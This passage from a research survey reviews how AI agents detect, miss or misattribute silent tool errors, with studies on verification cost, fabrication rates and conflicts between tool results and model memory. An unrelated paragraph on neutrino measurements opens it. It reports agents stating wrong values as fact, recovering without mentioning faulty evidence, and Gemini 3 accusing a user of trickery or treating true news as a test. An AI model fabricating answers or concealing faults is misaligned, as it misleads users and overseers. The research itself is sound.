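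CERN provided another two weeks of short pulses in May 2012. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports a difference of 0.6 ns between the neutrinos' arrival time and the time expected at the speed of light, and *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports a difference of 0.10 ns, based on 25 events. Both results are consistent with the speed of light.

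### What checks cost language-model agents

In the inventory example, a verification call that costs a few cents is easy to justify once the agent has seen the 50. Checking the result every morning, whatever it shows, is harder to justify. With a 0.7% chance of a source change or malfunction, an agent that accepts every result loses at most 0.007 × $300 = $2.10 a morning on average, so a daily check can't be worth more than that.

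In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) measured the overhead of two kinds of check on 80 multi-step tasks with silent errors. Two DeepSeek models attempted each task. One check was a program that compared tool results with learned rules and, when a result broke a rule, added a warning and a list of alternative tools. The other was a language model that reviewed the agent's proposed calls, using up to five extra model calls.

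| Check | Tasks completed | Total list price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 160 | $1.85 |
| Automatic check of results | 53 of 160 | $1.98 |
| Language-model reviewer | 35 of 160 | $11.09 |

The automatic check added 7% to the cost, and the reviewer added 498%. Each additional completed task cost about half a cent with the automatic check and $1.54 with the reviewer. The reviewer's gain was small and may be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reviewer inspected calls before they ran and so was not designed to catch wrong results. The researchers had also adapted it from another system, and they note that a better-calibrated reviewer could do better.

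All of these tasks contained a fault, which makes checks look more valuable than they would be in ordinary use. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate from their central estimates that the automatic check would do no net harm, however rare faults were. Using the pessimistic ends of their confidence intervals, they calculate that it would help only if at least about 32% of tasks contained a fault. On tasks without faults, the check's unnecessary warnings were followed by five extra successes and five extra failures.

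One experiment tested a policy of automatically calling a substitute tool after a reading. Agents completed 30 of 114 tasks with this policy and 27 without it. This is weak evidence about whether constant checking is worthwhile, because the policy produced only 19 extra readings and the experiment was too small to reliably detect an improvement of less than about 19 percentage points.

*HALLMARK* (2026) finds that error rates also matter when programs check citations. Simple rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation. A single language-model call costs cents. Agents that look things up average 2.0 to 2.9 model calls per citation and cost two to five times as much again, without a proportional gain in accuracy. The paper concludes that checking with language models is worth the cost mainly where errors are common or where a person later filters out the false alarms.

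The share of a check's flags that are correct depends on how common faults are. Suppose a check catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound results. If 30% of results are faulty, 87% of its flags are correct, but that share falls to 7% if only 0.5% of results are faulty.

Verification costs also add up when an agent's work has many steps. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that applying one verifier to one output can multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the delay by up to 28.9. Checking every step repeats this expense, but checking only the last step misses the chance to correct errors early. The paper scores a verifier by its gain in accuracy minus $\lambda$ times its cost, which is the value-of-information rule with $\lambda$ as the exchange rate between accuracy and money.

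Agents don't necessarily follow such a rule when they decide for themselves. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares models that never use a tool, always use it, or choose when to use it. It holds that a call is justified only if its expected benefit is positive, and that an agent on a limited budget should spend it where the expected gain is largest. Four of the seven models made redundant calls and performed worse. In two set-ups where GPT-5.5 chose when to search the web, the searches cost a total of $0.94 in one and $5.80 in the other. These were ordinary tool calls, but the same reasoning applies to verification.

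Agents may check too little when errors are silent. Kraishan found that agents took 0.56 extra steps on average after a silently corrupted value, compared with 1.85 after an error message about a renamed parameter. The extra steps included retries and new plans, so agents can't have made many verification calls on average after a corrupted value.

Developers can also train an agent to decide when to verify. *LocalAgent* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with the following reward, where $y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the agent's:

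$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha R_{\text{acc}} + \beta R_{\text{tool}} + \gamma R_{\text{fmt}} & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \\ \alpha R_{\text{acc}} + \max\big(\min(\beta R_{\text{tool}} + \gamma R_{\text{fmt}},\, \delta),\, -\epsilon\big) & \text{if } \hat{y} \neq y \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ a correct format. $R_{\text{tool}}$ depends on whether the training example is labeled as requiring a tool, requiring no tool, or allowing either. Failed, repeated and malformed calls get the lowest tool reward whatever the label. When the answer is wrong, $\delta$ and $-\epsilon$ limit how much the tool and format terms can add or subtract, so the agent can't make up for wrong answers with good tool use.

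This reward has no separate term for the cost of a call or the loss from a mistake, so the agent learns to account for them only as far as the labels reflect them. If verification became ten times as expensive, or the agent moved from cancellable orders to irreversible ones, the labels would no longer reflect when a check is worthwhile.

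## Whether language models notice wrong results that carry no error

An agent makes a verification call only if something prompts it to. An error message can do that, but a silent error has none, so the agent has to notice that the value itself looks wrong. Researchers test whether models notice by corrupting tool results and recording what the model does next.

### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave each one to a language model with a calculator output that was always wrong. If the correct answer was 25, the output might be 21 (a digit replaced), 205 (a digit inserted) or −25 (the sign flipped). They asked the model to refer to this output and didn't mention that it could be wrong.

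When a calculator returned wrong numbers without an error, the models' accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it, even for problems they could have solved themselves.

The researchers then made the task easier by adding 300 correct outputs and asking the models only to accept or reject each output. The table shows the results for prompts that neither warned the models about the calculator nor asked them to reason step by step.

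| Model | Correct answers with the broken calculator | Correct decisions to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 92% |
| Command-R | 16% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 92% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last column, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Still, to reach 79%, GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong outputs, yet it answered only 23% of the same problems correctly when it wasn't asked to judge the calculator. So models can detect many errors when asked that they would otherwise pass on. Agents aren't normally asked to judge their tools' outputs, so the accept-or-reject scores are an optimistic guide to what they do in practice.

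Whether a model rejected a wrong answer depended more on how many characters differed from the correct answer than on the numerical distance between the two. For example, 119 differs from 123 by two characters, while −123 differs by only one. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were best at spotting flipped signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R at spotting changes in magnitude, and Command-R+ at spotting a wrong last digit. All five models rejected errors much less often when the correct answer was above a million.

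Models also caught more errors in problems they could solve, but GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Command-R+ caught most of the errors even in problems they couldn't. An agent can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, any answer to 120 × 131 that doesn't end in zero is wrong.

The same researchers tested whether models notice errors that nobody had planted. In ALFRED, a simulation of a household robot, one program identifies objects and another chooses the next movement, and both make mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at the scene and accepted or rejected each program's output. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses errors or rejects sound outputs. The best scores, 65 for movements and 69 for objects, came with step-by-step reasoning and a warning or checklist. Without step-by-step reasoning, a warning or a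 checklist, GPT-4o scored only 43 on movements.

Both experiments test only detection. The arithmetic test also includes no real changes, since the answer to 120 × 131 is always the same. In that test, a model could distrust every surprising output and never wrongly reject a real change.

### Silent errors in the middle of a task

Kraishan tested agents that had a longer task to finish and no instruction to judge the tool. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with working simulations of systems such as a file store, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates before it answers, and an instruct model, which answers more directly. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

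Each model attempted every task twice under five conditions. One condition had no fault, and the others had a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. Only the wrong value produced no error message. The call succeeded, but a number was off by 20% to 60%, a list was missing an item, or a field had different contents. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.

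There were 1,920 trials in total, including 480 extra trials for one pair. Kraishan analysed 1,694 and excluded the rest because the fault never occurred, usually since the agent didn't call the affected tool.

| Condition | Agent reported a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | about 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
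| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials when the fault produced an error message. The rate was almost identical for all three such faults, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool for a new plan, so agents seem to respond to the message itself. When a tool returned wrong values without an error message, the detection rate was 32.5 points lower, at 58.8%. This estimate is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

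### Why the baseline matters

Taken alone, the 58.8% suggests that agents catch most wrong values. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where no fault occurred and the call succeeded. (This figure leaves out fault-free trials in which the simulated system returned an error of its own. Agents acknowledged 90% of those errors, as they should.)

Agents that complain this often will sometimes complain about a wrong value by coincidence. Suppose they make unfounded complaints at the same rate whether the value is right or wrong, and let $d$ be the share of wrong values they really detect. Then

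$$0.588 = 0.268 + (1 - 0.268)\,d$$

which gives $d \approx 0.44$. On this assumption, agents detected fewer than half of the wrong values.

If an agent reported problems at these rates in the inventory example, where 0.7% of results are wrong, only about 1.5% of its reports would concern a wrong result.

### What the agent's text leaves out

Kraishan used another language model to judge whether an agent had noticed a problem. This judge received the call, the result and the agent's next message, but no information about whether a fault had occurred. To check the judge, Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand. The judge's labels matched Kraishan's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had labelled. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement.

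Kraishan originally had a third category, for agents that noticed something odd and explained it away, but dropped it because agreement with three categories was only 0.47. The category would have been especially useful for studying attribution, because an agent that sees a stock of 50 and writes "a large order must have gone out" has noticed the surprise and chosen a cause for it.

The judge counts an agent as having missed the fault if it notices the problem but says nothing. This could affect the comparison between reasoning and instruct models. Averaged over the three pairs, reasoning models reported a problem after a fault less often than their instruct counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two groups recovered about equally often.

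Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps models think of another course of action more than it helps them check a value. Reasoning models may instead have noticed some problems while deliberating and acted on them without saying so in the text the judge saw, which would also produce fewer reports and more changes of plan.

The evidence for the difference is weak. Only the Qwen3 pair, taken alone, shows a clear drop in detection, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

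By contrast, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that stopping four agents from writing out their reasoning before each action raised the share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer from 17.3% to 25.6%. The share rose for every model. The experiment compared each model with itself, so differences in training can't explain the result. It shows that some written reasoning is better than none, but not that a model trained for long deliberation does better than an instruct model that already writes out its reasoning.

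### Noticing and recovering

In Kraishan's trials, agents recovered about as often when they reported a problem (55.6%) as when they didn't (55.7%). This comparison is misleading because wrong values were the hardest fault to notice but one of the easiest to recover from. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had reported a problem. Also adjusting for which model was running reduced this to about 1.3 times, which could be chance.

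The definition of recovery also misses some of the damage. A trial counted as recovered if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values is well within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

But the corruption changed only what the agent saw, not the underlying data. Suppose an account holds $1,000 and the tool returns $700. If the agent tells the user the balance is $700, the account still holds $1,000 at the end, so the trial counts as recovered. The recovery rate is therefore a poor measure of whether users got correct information.

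After a tool returned a wrong value, agents called it at least three times in a row in 22.2% of trials, the highest rate for any fault. They usually changed the arguments each time. Three or more identical calls in a row occurred in only 0.8% of trials, so agents rarely got stuck in a loop. Telling agents in the prompt to check every result made no measurable difference.

Kraishan's study measures detection and recovery separately, which most other studies don't. It doesn't measure attribution, so an agent that reported a problem got the same credit whether it blamed the tool, the data or its own request.

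### Errors that common sense could catch

A wrong but plausible value may be impossible to detect from the result alone, so missing it isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its ToolMaze benchmark. A language model generated the wrong results and was instructed to make every error detectable by common sense or basic logic alone. A tool might return a negative price, the weather in Tokyo instead of Beijing, a confirmed booking with no booking number, or a record last updated before it was created.

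Agents attempt each of the benchmark's 400 tasks without a fault and with four kinds of fault. A fault is either explicit, with an error message, or silent. It is also either transient, so that the next call works, or permanent, so that the agent needs another tool or has to stop and explain why it can't finish. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the nine models completed with a standard prompt.

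| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

GPT-5.5 completed 70.0% of tasks without a fault and an average of 31.2% with one, almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

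The two transient columns are the most informative because in both the agent only has to repeat the call. These models completed 49% to 68% of tasks when the fault produced an error message and 5.8% to 12% when it did not. Of the 100 tasks that had no alternative tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 87 when no fault occurred and none after a silent transient fault.

A prompt that warned about tool failures helped, but agents still recovered from only about 28% of silent transient faults, compared with 81.4% of explicit ones. For permanent faults, the gap was smaller, at 20.5 points, largely because agents recovered from only 38.1% of the explicit ones.

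These numbers look much worse than Kraishan's 58.8%, even though the errors should be easier to spot, partly because the studies measure different things. An agent in ToolMaze has to notice the fault, respond correctly and finish the rest of a task that usually takes five or more calls. Zhu and colleagues blame excessive trust in tool results, but their results don't distinguish agents that missed the fault from agents that noticed it and chose the wrong remedy.

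The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It required agents to take every fact from a tool call and never replace a tool result with their own knowledge. These rules don't forbid repeating a call, but they could make an agent more reluctant to question a price of −$50.

ToolMaze tests whether an agent can recover from a tool failure but hardly tests whether it can identify the cause, because the agent can recover by repeating the call and then switching tools. The bizarre results are always false, so the benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for disbelieving a real change.

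*ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that changing what a tool returned hurt every model more than changing the tool's interface, the user's request or how the tool ran. The hardest cases were those where the returned data was missing some of the evidence the agent needed. At least one model solved 48 of the 96 cases with light or medium losses, but only 1 of the 48 with heavy losses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 27.8% overall. A person reviewed 60 of these cases to judge whether the answer was still recoverable, and the paper concludes that models fail in some cases where people can still find the answer. In others, the information may be gone, and the agent should then say so.

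### How far the results apply to newer models

Larger models complete more tasks, but their ability to handle faults seems to improve more slowly. Zhu and colleagues compared six models whose developers publish their sizes. For every tenfold increase in size, the completion rate on tasks without a fault rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88. These figures are rough, because the models came from several developers and differed in much more than size. The completion rate is also easier to raise, because tasks without a fault require no recovery.

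ToolMaze tested the most capable models with published results on silent tool errors. As of early October 2026, no comparable results have turned up for the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Newer models may do considerably better, at least on errors they can catch with common sense.

### What happens after an unnoticed error

An agent that doesn't notice an error can give a wrong answer with full confidence. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often this happens with tools that work on real files and databases. Each of their 30 tasks had a known correct answer and another way to reach it. Four agents ran the tasks with nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs. The researchers sorted the outcomes into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications, meaning answers that stated wrong or unsupported values as fact.

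The share of runs that ended in fabrication ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. An agent's success rate is therefore not a reliable indicator of what it does when it fails.

The type of fault mattered too:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
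|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data is the closest of these to a silent error. In one run, a tool returned half of a sales table, and the agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The user would receive a wrong total with no sign that anything was missing. "Fabricated" is still a harsh word for this, since the agent's sum was right for the rows it had.

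The 38.3% probably understates the danger of partial data, because the agents in about 100 of the 324 runs never received incomplete data. In those runs, the fault either never occurred or changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

The researchers tested whether the content of the result affected how often agents fabricated by keeping the task and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. This is better evidence of the content's effect than the table, where different faults affected different tasks.

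The paper also claims that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. This is true in its data, but the effect is modest. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model explains 3.8%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Kaynar and colleagues call it "silent ingestion" when an agent takes faulty data as valid and builds on it. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once. These faults were persistent, so repeating the call would have returned damaged data again. A monitor that compared the agent's answer with the tool outputs caught few of the errors caused by partial data, because a wrong total matched the rows the agent had received.

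### When later evidence corrects the error

Agents do much better when only one result is wrong and the later ones are correct. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started from runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one important tool result with a corrupted one and let the agent continue with working tools.

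Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8%, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually missed wrong evidence written in fluent prose. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

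This silent recovery is hard to interpret. An agent may have noticed the contradiction and followed the better source without saying so. Or it may have ignored the corrupted passage, found the same fact in a later result, or already known the answer from training. The setup favours recovery, because every run had succeeded before the change and every later tool call returned accurate results. The study tests whether agents revise a belief when better evidence arrives, but not whether they can say why the earlier evidence was wrong.

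If the user only needs the final answer, it's fine for an agent to get it right without mentioning a tool's bad result. This is less useful if the tool will run again, because the agent's silence gives nobody a reason to repair it.

Errors can also reach the final answer when the tool works but the request is wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted each agent's first tool call and changed one argument to another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The tool then returned a correct result for a request the agent hadn't made. Across 1,085 such runs, 74.5% of final answers were wrong, compared with 52.4% in normal runs of the same task by the same model. In runs where every tool call went through without an error, the share of wrong answers rose by 44.7 percentage points. Gurram altered only the first call, so an agent that noticed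 the wrong result could have repeated the call.

A panel of three language models that judged the answers missed most of this damage, estimating that the change had raised the error rate by only 2.5 points. The benchmark's reference answers described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", instead of giving the correct values, so a judge couldn't tell whether a temperature was right. Gurram recomputed the correct values from the simulated tools. The study measures how far an error spreads, not whether the agent notices it, but it shows that a test, like an agent, can overlook a silent error because the answer has the right form.

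### Looking for surprise inside the model

A model might register a wrong result internally without mentioning it. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the probabilities a language model assigns to text. A model can estimate how likely each piece of a tool result is before reading it, and a result is surprising in this sense if its estimated probability is low.

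The researchers measured the surprise of a result $x$ in two ways:

$$S_k(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x \mid c_k), \qquad G(x) = S_1(x) - S_0(x)$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of the result in tokens, the small pieces of text that the model processes. For $S_0$, the model has only the tool's schema as context. For $S_1$, it also has the conversation so far, including earlier tool results. The difference $G$ measures how much the conversation changes the surprise.

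Suppose a sound result has an $S_0$ of 1.0 and an $S_1$ of 0.4 (invented numbers). The conversation makes the result easier to predict, so $G$ is −0.6. If a changed field contradicts something earlier in the conversation, $S_1$ might rise to 0.7 while $S_0$ stays at 1.0, making $G$ −0.3. A result that doesn't look like normal output from the tool should have a high $S_0$.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, in the role of a customer-service agent for a shop. At one point in each of 53 tasks, the agent looks up an order. The researchers compared the true record with up to three altered versions:

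- **Error message.** $S_0$ rose in all 53 cases. This isn't a silent error, but it shows that the measure works when the form of the result is wrong.
- **Wrong payment method.** The record contained a valid-looking payment identifier that didn't belong to the customer. $G$ rose in 30 of 37 cases. All 30 were among the 31 cases where the correct identifier had already appeared in the conversation.
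- **Wrong order status.** The record contained another permitted status. $G$ rose in 26 of 46 cases, close to what chance would produce.

The measure can therefore catch a contradiction between two pieces of text, such as two different identifiers, but it misses an inconsistent result that fits the schema when the model has to work out the contradiction, for instance from the shop's rules or the customer's description of the order.

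The wrong status was the hardest error to detect, yet it changed the model's most probable next action in 15 cases, either at that point or later in the tasks. In 9 of them, the new action would have modified the shop's records, and in none would it have re-read the data to check. After an error message, by contrast, 16 of 28 such changes were to a tool that re-reads data. The cases are few, and the researchers replayed fixed sequences of actions instead of letting the agent act on its own, so these results show tendencies rather than completed mistakes.

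Of these studies, Xu and colleagues' comes closest to testing attribution. They want to distinguish failed or incomplete results, which call for a retry, from inconsistent ones, which call for an independent source. But an inconsistent result isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers excluded tasks where the true record already conflicted with what the customer believed, and such conflicts are common in real shops. If the shop had really sent out an order since the customer last looked, the true record would get the same scores as a falsified one with the same text.

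## When a tool contradicts what the model remembers

An agent can compare a tool result with model memory, which is what the language model learned in training and can state without a tool. This check uses the fewest resources because it needs no extra call. It can't help the inventory agent, since no training text contains this morning's stock levels, but many tools return facts that a model may already know.

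Suppose an agent looks up PayPal's chief executive in a company directory. The model remembers Alex Chriss, but the directory returns Enrique Lores. PayPal may have appointed someone new, which would be a real change. The directory may now list the chair of the board instead, which would be a source change. Or it may have returned another company's record by mistake. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives 1 March 2026 as the day Lores took over, so the change was real. But if a model's training data ends before that day, it can't tell from memory whether the directory's answer is a true update or a wrong record.

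### How much a mismatch tells the agent

Let $w$ be the share of tool results that are wrong and $m$ the chance that the model's memory is wrong or out of date. If the two err independently, and a wrong result never happens to match the memory, then

$$P(\text{tool wrong} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)\,m}$$

The next table uses invented figures and assumes that 1% of tool results are wrong.

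| Fact | Chance that memory is wrong | Chance that the tool is wrong after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a large country | 0.1% | 91% |
| Birthplace of a minor politician | 5% | 17% |
| Chief executive, 18 months after training, if 10% change each year | 15% | 6% |

Memory is therefore a good check on famous facts that never change. For a fact that changes often, a mismatch is usually news.

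Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, measured this limit in language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They scored how strongly a claim $c$ contradicts a model's memory by comparing it with the model's own answer $\hat{y}$:

$$g(c) = s(c) - s(\hat{y})$$

Here $s$ is the average surprise per token, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. At a gap of 6, the threshold for holding a claim back, the model assigns the claim's tokens a probability about 400 times lower than those of its own answer.

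The score separated lies about familiar facts from true facts about unfamiliar people fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true claim, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score barely separated lies from legitimate updates to familiar facts, with an AUC of 0.53. These models were learning from a stream of claims, not calling tools, but a tool result that contradicts memory poses the same problem.

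An agent could make some allowance for the age of what it remembers if it knew where its memory ends, but models often get that date wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy dropped in September 2023, while OpenAI gives July 2024 as the end of its training data and the model itself gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse after February 2023 but didn't collapse until December 2024, so its memory of the period between was patchy.

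*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about any events from November 2023 onward. With a different prompt, it revealed knowledge of a meeting between Biden and Xi that month.

### The MemToC benchmark

To test how models settle these conflicts, researchers need to know which source is right. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, arranged this in four steps:

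1. They selected 542 factual questions with short answers that they could verify, such as names, places and dates.
2. They prepared a plausible wrong answer of the same type for each question, for example another person from a similar period.
3. They asked each model the question without a tool and required a best guess. This shows whether its memory is right.
4. They asked again with a tool result. It was correct, wrong or an error message, or there was no result at all.

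Whether each source is right gives four cases:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Give the shared answer | Keep the remembered answer |
| **Memory wrong** | Follow the tool | Reject both and report the conflict |

The main results come from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions).

| Model | Kept a correct answer against a wrong tool | Followed a correct tool when memory was wrong | Repeated the tool when both were wrong |
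|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |

These models mostly followed the tool whether or not it was right. The first column may be too favorable. Varlamov and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because the models had to guess where they might otherwise have said they didn't know.

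Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool results, and none of the responses mentioned that the tool result contradicted the model's memory.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did only a little better. It kept a correct answer in 21% of cases and followed a correct tool in 96%. When both sources were wrong, it repeated the tool's answer in 85% of cases. The study included no proprietary models.

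The percentages also depend on the prompt. Across three wordings of the same instructions, how often a model kept correct answers varied by 7 to 15 percentage points, which was enough to reverse the ranking of models. Qwen2.5 7B followed a wrong value 35 points less often when it was presented as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, but it also followed a right value 25 points less often, so much of the change was a general drop in following the value, whether it was right or wrong.

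MemToC tests whether a model can choose between a good source and a bad one. It doesn't cover real change, because it compares every answer with one fixed correct value.

### Why preference alone is a poor measure

Suppose a study reports only that a model sided with its tool in 90% of conflicts. Siding with the tool that often is excellent if the tool was right in nearly all of them, but harmful if the model's memory was right instead.

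An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues shows how much this varies. They count a conflict whenever a model gives different answers to a question with and without tools:

$$f(q) \neq f(q;\mathcal{T})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $q$ the question and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tools. This definition doesn't specify which answer is correct, but the researchers could check afterwards because the questions came from exams and mathematics benchmarks with known answers.

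GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. The tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, the remembered one on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. In conflicts where one answer was right, following the tool would have been correct 73% of the time. For QwQ, a model with 32 billion parameters, the same policy would have been correct only 14% of the time, because the remembered answer was right on 33.4% of questions and the tool-based one on 5.6%. (The paper gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the rates it lists for seven models average 39.9%.)

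Cheng and colleagues list outdated knowledge, bad data from tools and misuse of tools as causes of these conflicts. They add that the tool's information can also be outdated. They don't separately list a change in the source or a memory that was never right. Misuse may explain QwQ's results, since a tool-based answer is only as good as the model's use of the tool. Conflicts were most common in mathematics, where correct answers don't change over time, so the model's own calculation errors probably caused many of them.

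MemToC's two rates also make it possible to ask whether a model's judgment adds anything. Consider only conflicts in which exactly one source is right, and let $q$ now stand for the share in which it is the tool. A model that always follows the tool is correct in a share $q$ of them. Llama 3.1 8B is correct in

$$0.931\,q + 0.171\,(1-q)$$

This is higher than $q$ only when $q$ is below about 71%. For the other three models, the limit is between 40% and 44%. With a reasonably reliable tool, all four would do better by always accepting its results. They resist some wrong results but reject too many correct ones. Fine-tuning improved this balance in only two of the four.

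### Refusing to believe true news

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correct result because it doesn't fit the model's memory. The best-known case involves Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it a day before its release on 18 November 2025, and it refused to believe him that the year was 2025. It had no internet access at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery but accepted the date once it had a tool to go online.

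*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes another user who had Gemini 3 Pro edit a newsletter about recent AI developments. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model thought that date was in the future and that GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, was imaginary.

Models didn't always believe search results that contradicted what they remembered. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had dismissed 2026 search results, including one from a government website, as satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it decided that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it.

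The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time on these theories. A few conversations can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can express doubt in its reasoning without raising a false alarm in its answer.

In other settings, models did reject true information. Metales and Grabenheinrich had language models judge new claims, and the models rejected some updates that a trusted source supported. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that was too skeptical of unusual but genuine events. A second model searched for reports of an event and took the lack of clear results as proof that it hadn't happened. An agent that checks very recent news this way could easily dismiss a true result, because other sources may not have covered it yet.

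### Testing models on facts that changed

Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, including athlete transfers, deaths, company results and drug label warnings. They showed the models the current and outdated versions of each fact and asked whether each version was accurate. Without search, the models were right about 46% to 58% of the claims they agreed to judge, which is close to guessing.

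Search helped every model. With a fixed set of ten search results per fact, accuracy rose to between 77% and 94%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, reached 97.5% with its own web search.

The PayPal example comes from one of Luna's failures. In August 2026 it searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and wrongly confirmed that Chriss was still chief executive, citing an old article on PayPal's website. The article matched the model's memory, but that was poor evidence because both dated from before the change.

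The study also measured how often models failed to accept a change. With fixed search results, they rejected a current claim in 568 of 2,640 trials (22%) and endorsed an outdated one in 490 of 2,627 (19%). These rates are higher than the accuracy figures suggest, probably because they include harder tasks such as finding a supporting quotation. Failures clustered on the same claims. Trials with fixed results failed 45% of the time on claims that Luna had wrongly rejected using its own search, compared with 18% on claims it had judged correctly.

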